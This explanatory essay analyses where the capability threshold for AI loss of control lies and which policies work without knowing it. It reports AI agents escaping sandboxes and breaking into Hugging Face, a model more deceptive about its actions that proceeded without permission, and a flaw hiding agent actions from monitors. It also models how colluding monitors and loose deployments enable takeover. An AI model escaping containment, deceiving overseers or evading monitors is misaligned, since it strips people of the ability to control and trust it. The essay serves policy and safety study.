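But a determination based on a forecast is harder to check than one based on a test. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The material it removed from the public assessment included the forecasts that METR saw. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so it may declare a threshold met while it is still unsure. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

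### The safeguards that followed

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic planned to make its AI harder to steal and to start monitoring everything in its AI development by the time it reached the threshold. The second goal, called "eyes on everything" in the policy, involves recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

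Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that by 6 October, almost three months before the deadline, it had met one related goal by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Its assessment of the system concerned safeguards against biological weapons, which makes the assessment more relevant to misuse than to loss of control.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) renewed his call for slower AI development and announced several more voluntary steps by Anthropic.

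The measure most relevant to the research threshold is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that goes beyond the current frontier before using it to help develop more capable successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

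Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

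The delay was not a response to the determination of 10 November either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Both decisions may reflect the same concern, but the delay can't show that the threshold worked as a trigger, because the delay came first. The post also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or see how the company distinguishes safety research, which the waiting period allows, from capabilities research.

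Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's waiting period hopelessly inadequate and considers a case in which AI improves itself over six more generations. In that case, Anthropic's rule would add at most 12 weeks in total, while the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry would add 12 to 18 months.

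Even these figures may overstate the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. According to The Indian Express, three internal Anthropic models finished training between July and October. If a new one arrives every six weeks, the rule keeps the newest model out of capabilities research for a third of that time, but the previous model is only six weeks older. The delay gives safety researchers first use of the new model and some time to find its faults before capabilities researchers use it to help build another.

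### A faster pace from an unknown distance

Anthropic's threshold is a rate of progress, but the danger threshold is a level of capability. A developer with weak models could meet Anthropic's threshold by doubling its pace, while one with far stronger models could miss it by improving steadily. If Anthropic's progress fell back below twice the baseline rate, its models would still be as capable as before.

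A doubled pace, if it lasts, halves the time left before AI reaches the danger threshold, but METR's measurements can't show how much time is left. They track how quickly models improve at well-specified tasks. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its research staff.

After METR's report, Christiano said there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months" (quoted by Zvi in *AI #194*). He may be right, but someone could accept every number in METR's report and still think AI was many years from being able to take control.

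## Is there a single threshold at all?

There may be no single danger threshold, although people who argue about how far AI is from it usually assume there is one. The level of capability at which irreversible loss of control becomes possible may vary so much with a system's surroundings that no single number describes it. People might also lose control so gradually that no level of capability marks the loss.

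### One model in two settings

The level of AI capability that makes irreversible loss of control possible depends on a system's circumstances, so it is not a single number. The threshold is higher when people have stronger defences against intrusion and when other AI systems provide stronger checks. It is lower when the system's permissions already give it more of what it would need to take control, and when more copies of it can work together.

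For illustration, suppose that taking lasting control requires 1,000 hours of skilled work against ordinary defences, and that a model can do it once its time horizon covers each copy's share. Copies also get in one another's way, so four of them only halve the share that each must do. Then

T = 1,000 × D × R × (1 − P) / √N hours

The table starts with a closely guarded system and loosens one condition at a time.

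| Situation | D | R | P | N | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely guarded system | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2,000 hours |
| The operator grants broad permissions | 2 | 2 | 80% | 4 | 400 hours |
| The operator also runs more copies | 2 | 2 | 80% | 100 | 80 hours |
| The operator also removes the AI monitors | 2 | 1 | 80% | 100 | 40 hours |
| Defences also fall to the ordinary level | 1 | 1 | 80% | 100 | 20 hours |

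A model with a 100-hour horizon is far too weak to take control in the first row and five times as capable as it needs to be in the last. It crosses the threshold in the third row, when the operator starts more copies. None of the four changes would have been enough alone. Even a perfect forecast of the model's capability would not have predicted the crossing, because the model stayed the same throughout.

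Nobody knows the real formula for how an AI system's capabilities and surroundings combine to make loss of control possible. Stix and colleagues divide the surroundings into deployment context (what a system is for and where it runs), affordances (the resources and opportunities it has) and permissions, but they do not try to combine these into a number. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety-critical industries that treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures. They point out that the arrangement could become dangerous even if every AI in it worked exactly as its developers trained it to.

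The checks that rival AI systems provide are probably the hardest part to estimate. If three monitors each catch 80% of takeover attempts and fail independently, fewer than 1% of attempts get past all three. But if there is also a 10% chance that the monitors share a fault or side with the attacker, about 11% get past all three, and adding more monitors of the same kind cannot bring that below 10%.

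A model also runs in many places at once, so the lowest threshold among them matters more than the average. If 5,000 organisations use a model and each has a 0.1% chance of running it in dangerously loose conditions, there is a 99% chance that at least one does. Most of these organisations would be poor places to start a takeover, since controlling a small company's computers would not bring an AI close to controlling the world. An AI developer, a large cloud company or an army would be a much better place to start, and there are far fewer of those to watch.

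Surroundings also change over time. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider access and more important work, which would lower T while capability rose. In the earlier example, a 16-hour horizon that doubled every four months reached a fixed threshold of 2,000 hours in about 28 months. The horizon would reach the threshold in about 21 months if the threshold halved every year, and in about 42 months if better defences doubled the threshold every year.

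### Losing control without a takeover

In some accounts, people lose control without any AI trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could cause people to permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. People control these systems explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need people in order to work. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably content.

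AI weakens this second kind of control whenever it replaces someone. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or healthy. Losing control in one area then leads to losing it in others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on lobbying for fewer restrictions on AI, and AI-made news and entertainment can make those policies seem normal. Voters may keep all their formal rights while the people and institutions they elect depend too heavily on AI systems to switch them off.

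People could gradually be disempowered without any AI system wanting power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* notes that this could happen even if developers succeeded in preventing AI systems from scheming against people. The systems would only have to be good enough and cheap enough to replace people in the roles that give people influence, which would not require them to be brilliant hackers or strategists.

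Kulveit and colleagues write of a position "from which it is impossible to recover", so they think there is a point of no return, but they leave locating such tipping points to future research. A simple model shows how one could pass unnoticed. Suppose that people can defend their influence as long as they hold at least 40% of it, and that their distance from 40%, above or below, grows by a quarter each year. If their share slips to 39%, it will fall by only a quarter of a percentage point the next year, too little for anyone to measure. After sixteen years it will be below 5%. Without some outside change, the loss will have been certain since the first year, but most of it will have come in the last few years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) similarly borrows the phrase "Gradually, and then suddenly" from Hemingway's description of going bankrupt.

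The cost of undoing a country's dependence on AI may instead keep rising without any tipping point. If it were 1% of national income today and doubled every year, it would reach 64% in six years. Recovery would never become strictly impossible, but eventually nobody would be willing to pay for it. The point of no return would then depend on how much people were prepared to give up, and countries would reach it at different times.

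In either case, the point of no return is a level of dependence on AI rather than a level of capability. Even if AI stopped improving, people could still reach that point by adopting existing models, if those models were good enough.

The best objection is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers and include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. Jedlička expects strikes, political movements and perhaps violent conflict. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI, and many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. He also thinks that Europe, China and the United States will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single, gradual loss of control worldwide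 less likely.

Jedlička is right that the decline is not inevitable, but his examples also show why it is dangerous. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect on its use, and AI could put many more workers in their position. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a powerful group that defends it. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting, but at that stage those people may see little reason to resist.

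### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any level of capability will bring sudden danger. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, people who worry about superintelligence assume that capability leads to power. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation affect whether it does, and that most safety work should focus on these. In Wladawsky-Berger's summary (2025), they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more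 and more jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

The next month, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) stated the conclusion more bluntly: "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts." It argued that nobody would need to act on the news if a company announced that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the thesis, describing a long chain of causes between better AI and its effects on society, with benefits and risks arriving when people deploy it.

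Narayanan later made the argument conditional, telling a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*). He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but he still denies that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is about jobs, and it could be true even if a laboratory achievement made loss of control possible. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he calls existential threats a valid worry but expects so many bottlenecks that AI's effects will take decades.

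Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is a good reason to treat the threshold as dependent on an AI's surroundings. Their argument that slow adoption offers protection is weaker. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and the model mainly responsible was internal. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by giving them computers and tools, and that better isolation would have stopped them. But deployment then begins inside the laboratory, where the decades that businesses take to adopt a technology offer no protection.

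Their essay also predicts that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI outdid professional fundraisers, is modest evidence against this, though the sums were only pennies and went to charity.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan expects AI to take over much of the decision-making even of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. When machines took over physical work, people could move to mental work, and the post asks what they will do when machines take over that too. If AI takes over such decisions slowly, the result could look much like gradual disempowerment. The normal-technology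 view is therefore a better argument against a sudden takeover than against a slow loss of control.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about speed could still believe that AI will eventually become too powerful for institutions to restrain.

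### Could any surroundings contain a superintelligence?

The main reply to those who stress an AI's surroundings is that these may stop mattering once the AI is superior enough. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that AI with superhuman intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act on its own would be "inherently uncontrollable", because people could neither understand nor predict it. He also expects such systems to work hundreds of times faster than people. Even at 100 times human speed, if a company took ten days to notice an intrusion, the AI would have had the equivalent of almost three years to prepare.

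If he is right, there is still a threshold, but it is a wide band with a lower and an upper edge. Let L be the value of T in the loosest surroundings where anyone runs a powerful system, and U its value in the strictest surroundings that people would really maintain. Below L, AI cannot take control anywhere. Between L and U, the outcome depends on the surroundings. Above U, no realistic precautions are enough. In the illustration above, L is 20 hours and U is 2,000.

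Aguirre's argument for an upper edge is incomplete, since people can control things they cannot predict. The owner of a chess program cannot predict its moves but can still unplug it. Superior skill also can't overcome every restriction. Even the best chess program can't win with only a king. An AI that could only produce mathematical proofs, for a simple program to check, might be far more intelligent than people and still unable to take over.

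But few companies would be satisfied with a machine that only writes proofs. They want AI to run laboratories, manage businesses and write software, and each of these jobs lets it affect the world in ways people would struggle to check. For systems with that much freedom, an upper edge is very plausible. No one knows whether it lies just above today's models or far beyond them, and engineering offers little help in finding it. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method would work for superintelligence at all.

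### Which policies does a blurred threshold affect?

A threshold that shifts with deployment conditions is the biggest problem for policies that approve a model once, based on its test scores. The approval is reliable only under the conditions the testers assumed, and a customer could later add permissions or copies that make the same model dangerous. Regulators would have to either repeat the assessment whenever conditions changed significantly or set the limit for the least restricted deployment, which would make it unnecessarily strict for all others.

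Policies that change the surroundings depend less on knowing where the threshold is. In the formula above, reducing P from 80% to 60% doubles T whether taking control requires 1,000 hours of work or 100,000. People can therefore know that the change helps without locating the threshold, though they can't know whether it helps enough. Aguirre's proposed cap on the computing power used to run AI would work partly in this way, since it would limit how many copies could run and how fast. His cap on training limits capability itself, so whoever sets it has to guess how much capability is too much.

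A gradual threshold also makes small mistakes less dangerous. Suppose that a system's chance of succeeding at a takeover rises evenly from zero at a 100-hour horizon to certainty at 1,100 hours. A developer that means to stop at 100 hours but reaches 150 has built a system with a 5% chance of success if it tries. With a sharp threshold at 100 hours, the same mistake would make success certain. But a gradual threshold also makes it harder to agree on where to stop. Each further hour adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, so a developer under pressure can always argue that one more hour adds too little risk to be worth disputing.

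## What can be decided without knowing where the threshold lies?

AI developers and governments have to decide what to do about the next model even though nobody knows how close it is to the danger threshold. They can choose from five main policies or combine them. The table shows what they would need to know to apply each one.

| Policy | What people must know about capability | What they must know about the danger threshold |
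|---|---|---|
| A cap on training | How capable a model trained at the cap could be | A level that is safely below it |
| Company thresholds with a safety margin | How capable each model is, and how fast models improve between tests | Roughly where it lies |
| A safety argument before training continues | What the model could do against its safeguards | Nothing, if the safeguards would hold anyway |
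| A slower pace | How fast models are improving | That it still lies ahead |
| Stronger defences | Which kinds of attack to expect | Nothing to begin with, but its location to know when the defences are enough |

### A cap below every plausible threshold

People can avoid a threshold they cannot locate by staying below the lowest level where it might be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes doing this worldwide. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

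Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They chose a low limit on training computation because setting it too high could be disastrous. Developers have already exceeded it, using about four times as much computation for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about five times as much for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Neither model has taken control of anything, which is some evidence that the limit is low enough. Choosing the limit doesn't require knowing how far above it the danger begins.

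However, the cap limits computing power rather than capability. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after three years a model trained at the cap would match one trained today with 27 times as much computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. If that research continued anyway, the coalition could use a capability forecast to work out how quickly it had to lower the cap to stop capability from rising.

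Proponents of an agreement to cap AI development admit that it would give up useful AI capabilities, burden industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. It might have to last for decades. A cap set too low would bring these drawbacks for no benefit, and one set too high would bring most of them and might still allow loss of control.

The main objection is that governments will not agree to it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet, but argue that countries could introduce the agreement in stages. They also think countries could check on one another, because advanced training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which are worth about $500,000, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

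Some American politicians want a ban with a different limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw "AI too powerful for humans to control". This limit is easier to support than a number but harder to enforce, because it is the danger threshold itself.

### Company thresholds and the problem of rivals

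Company thresholds work only if they trigger safeguards before a model reaches the danger threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. The gap between a company's threshold and the danger threshold has to allow for how much models improve between tests and how much a test might underestimate their capabilities.

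Suppose a company tests its models every three months, time horizons double every four months, and a test may reveal only half of a model's true horizon. Horizons grow by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, and doubling that to allow for the underestimate gives a safety factor of about 3.4. If the company thinks danger begins at 167 hours, it should act when a test shows 50 hours. If horizons doubled every two months, it should act at 30 hours.

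A capability forecast is useful because it determines the size of the margin. But if danger began at 40 hours, a company waiting for a result of 50 hours would act too late, however good its forecast. A company that set its threshold much too low would pay for safeguards on harmless models, and its staff might learn to ignore the alarms.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, early company policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. The strongest objection is that a company that halts alone takes on all the disadvantages while its rivals continue. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not increase.

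In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable case for this change, because if only the most careful developer stops, the world may reach the danger threshold at about the same time, with less careful companies in the lead. But if every company followed Anthropic's rule, none would pause in a close race, even if they would all prefer a pause that applied to everyone. Amodei favors legislation, which he calls the only way to make all companies comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

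### Making developers argue that a system is safe

Under company thresholds, training continues unless a test reveals a danger. Governments or companies could reverse this burden of proof by requiring a safety case, so that not knowing where the threshold lies becomes a reason to stop. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same idea to decisions about developing a system.

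A developer may not need to locate the threshold if it can argue that its safeguards would hold even against a model that was trying to escape. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published safety guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their three parts: training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. For example, OpenAI recommends an alert system that can automatically pause a training run before it leads to harm. The guidelines do not cover how a company uses or releases a finished model, but OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

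Nobody yet knows how to make these arguments rigorous. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and expects them to be harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Reviewers with a lenient standard might approve a dangerous system, while a very strict standard could stop all advanced training. The best reply is that critics can challenge a developer's argument more easily once it is written down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement.

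Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* largely gives up on confident arguments of this kind. It proposes instead that developers run many different tests for misalignment and, when a test finds a problem, rewind part of the training, fix the likely cause and try again.

The danger is that a misaligned model will pass after enough attempts. Suppose that the tests pass every aligned model and miss 2% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 2% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 95% of attempts do, the figure is 28%. The same tests are therefore much less reassuring if alignment is hard. According to the essay, the method is also likely to start failing once models are substantially better than people at reasoning. A developer relying on it would have to estimate when this second threshold is reached, which the essay says "is not trivial".

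### Slowing down, or raising the threshold

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter on "pacing the frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He came to this view because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

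Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

People can slow down without knowing where the threshold lies, but how much time they gain depends on where it is. In the earlier example of a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months, companies could slow the doubling to every six months, or people could strengthen their defences enough to double the danger threshold.

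| Danger threshold today | Time gained by slowing down | Time gained by doubling the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | under 3 months | 4 months |
| 167 hours | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2,000 hours | 14 months | 4 months |

Slowing down gains the least time when the threshold is closest. To gain one extra year before a 40-hour threshold, companies would have to lengthen the doubling time to 13 months. Capability forecasts can show whether companies are slowing down, but not which threshold in the table is the real one.

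Under the hazard formula, a slower pace also helps only if people learn something useful in the time they gain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptably small. Amodei could point to how much researchers are learning from current models, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

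Others object that a slowdown would help less careful rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants independent evaluators inside each company to check that it keeps its promises. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

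Better defences gain the same four months in every row of the table, so they are a good choice for people who don't know where the threshold lies. But four months is not long, and defenders would have to double the threshold repeatedly to keep up. Stix and colleagues think people may have to hold off the danger this way permanently, by combining monitoring, limits on what AI systems can affect, and emergency plans.

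OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. In tests before October, these agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Companies could offset this protection by giving better-guarded systems more access and more important work. Weak defences might be worse than none if they made people overconfident, while excessive ones would make AI slower and less useful. But good network security also protects against criminals, so much of the money would be well spent even if the danger threshold were very far away.

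### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. It paused for two weeks in August, while it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, though Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links that pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after another model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

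OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October, after repairing the weaknesses its own agents had found. Outsiders could not fully confirm that the repairs were adequate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

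OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview Mowshowitz quotes, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI could make these decisions without knowing where the danger threshold was, because it was reacting to particular faults. But such a pause ends when the company has repaired the fault, and it barely affects how capable AI becomes. If horizons double every four months, 11 days of lost progress amounts to about 6% growth in horizons. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial". At the same doubling rate,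 that delay amounts to about 27%. This is an overestimate, since UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Both delays are small compared with the uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

### A limit that can move

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to exceed a shared level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as models improve, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

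OpenAI can therefore forecast its measure to two decimal places without knowing what a model at that level could do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that Pachocki accepts that companies' scores are hard to compare, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that these limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Changing them makes sense if better defences also raise the danger threshold, but somebody has to judge how far it has risen, and companies would profit from an optimistic estimate. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

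Amodei published his outline for a law on the same day. It would require companies to assess risks before training and before release, let regulators block unsafe models, and make companies meet safety standards before building more capable models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that American legislation has largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Getting every leading developer to agree will be difficult, as The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warned in October.

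### If the threshold is far away

People who think the danger threshold is far away have a serious objection to slowing down, because an unnecessary delay would cause deaths that nobody can undo. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who think the threshold is near can reply that a short delay or a smaller release achieves little if the next model could already take control.

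Suppose two people agree that permanent loss of control would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of AI's benefits. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing control by more than 0.1 percentage points. If one person expects the delay to reduce that chance from 10% to 8%, they should value the reduction at 20 years of benefits, far more than the year lost to the delay. If the other expects a reduction from 0.02% to 0.01%, they should value it at only a tenth of a year. They could therefore disagree about the delay even if both accept the same capability forecast and reason correctly from it.

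They could still agree on defences such as giving AI systems only the access they need, because little would be lost if the threshold were far away. A cap that might last for decades is much harder to agree on. It would be an enormous waste if the threshold were far off, but it may be the only one of the five policies strict enough to stop developers from building the next model if that model could take control.
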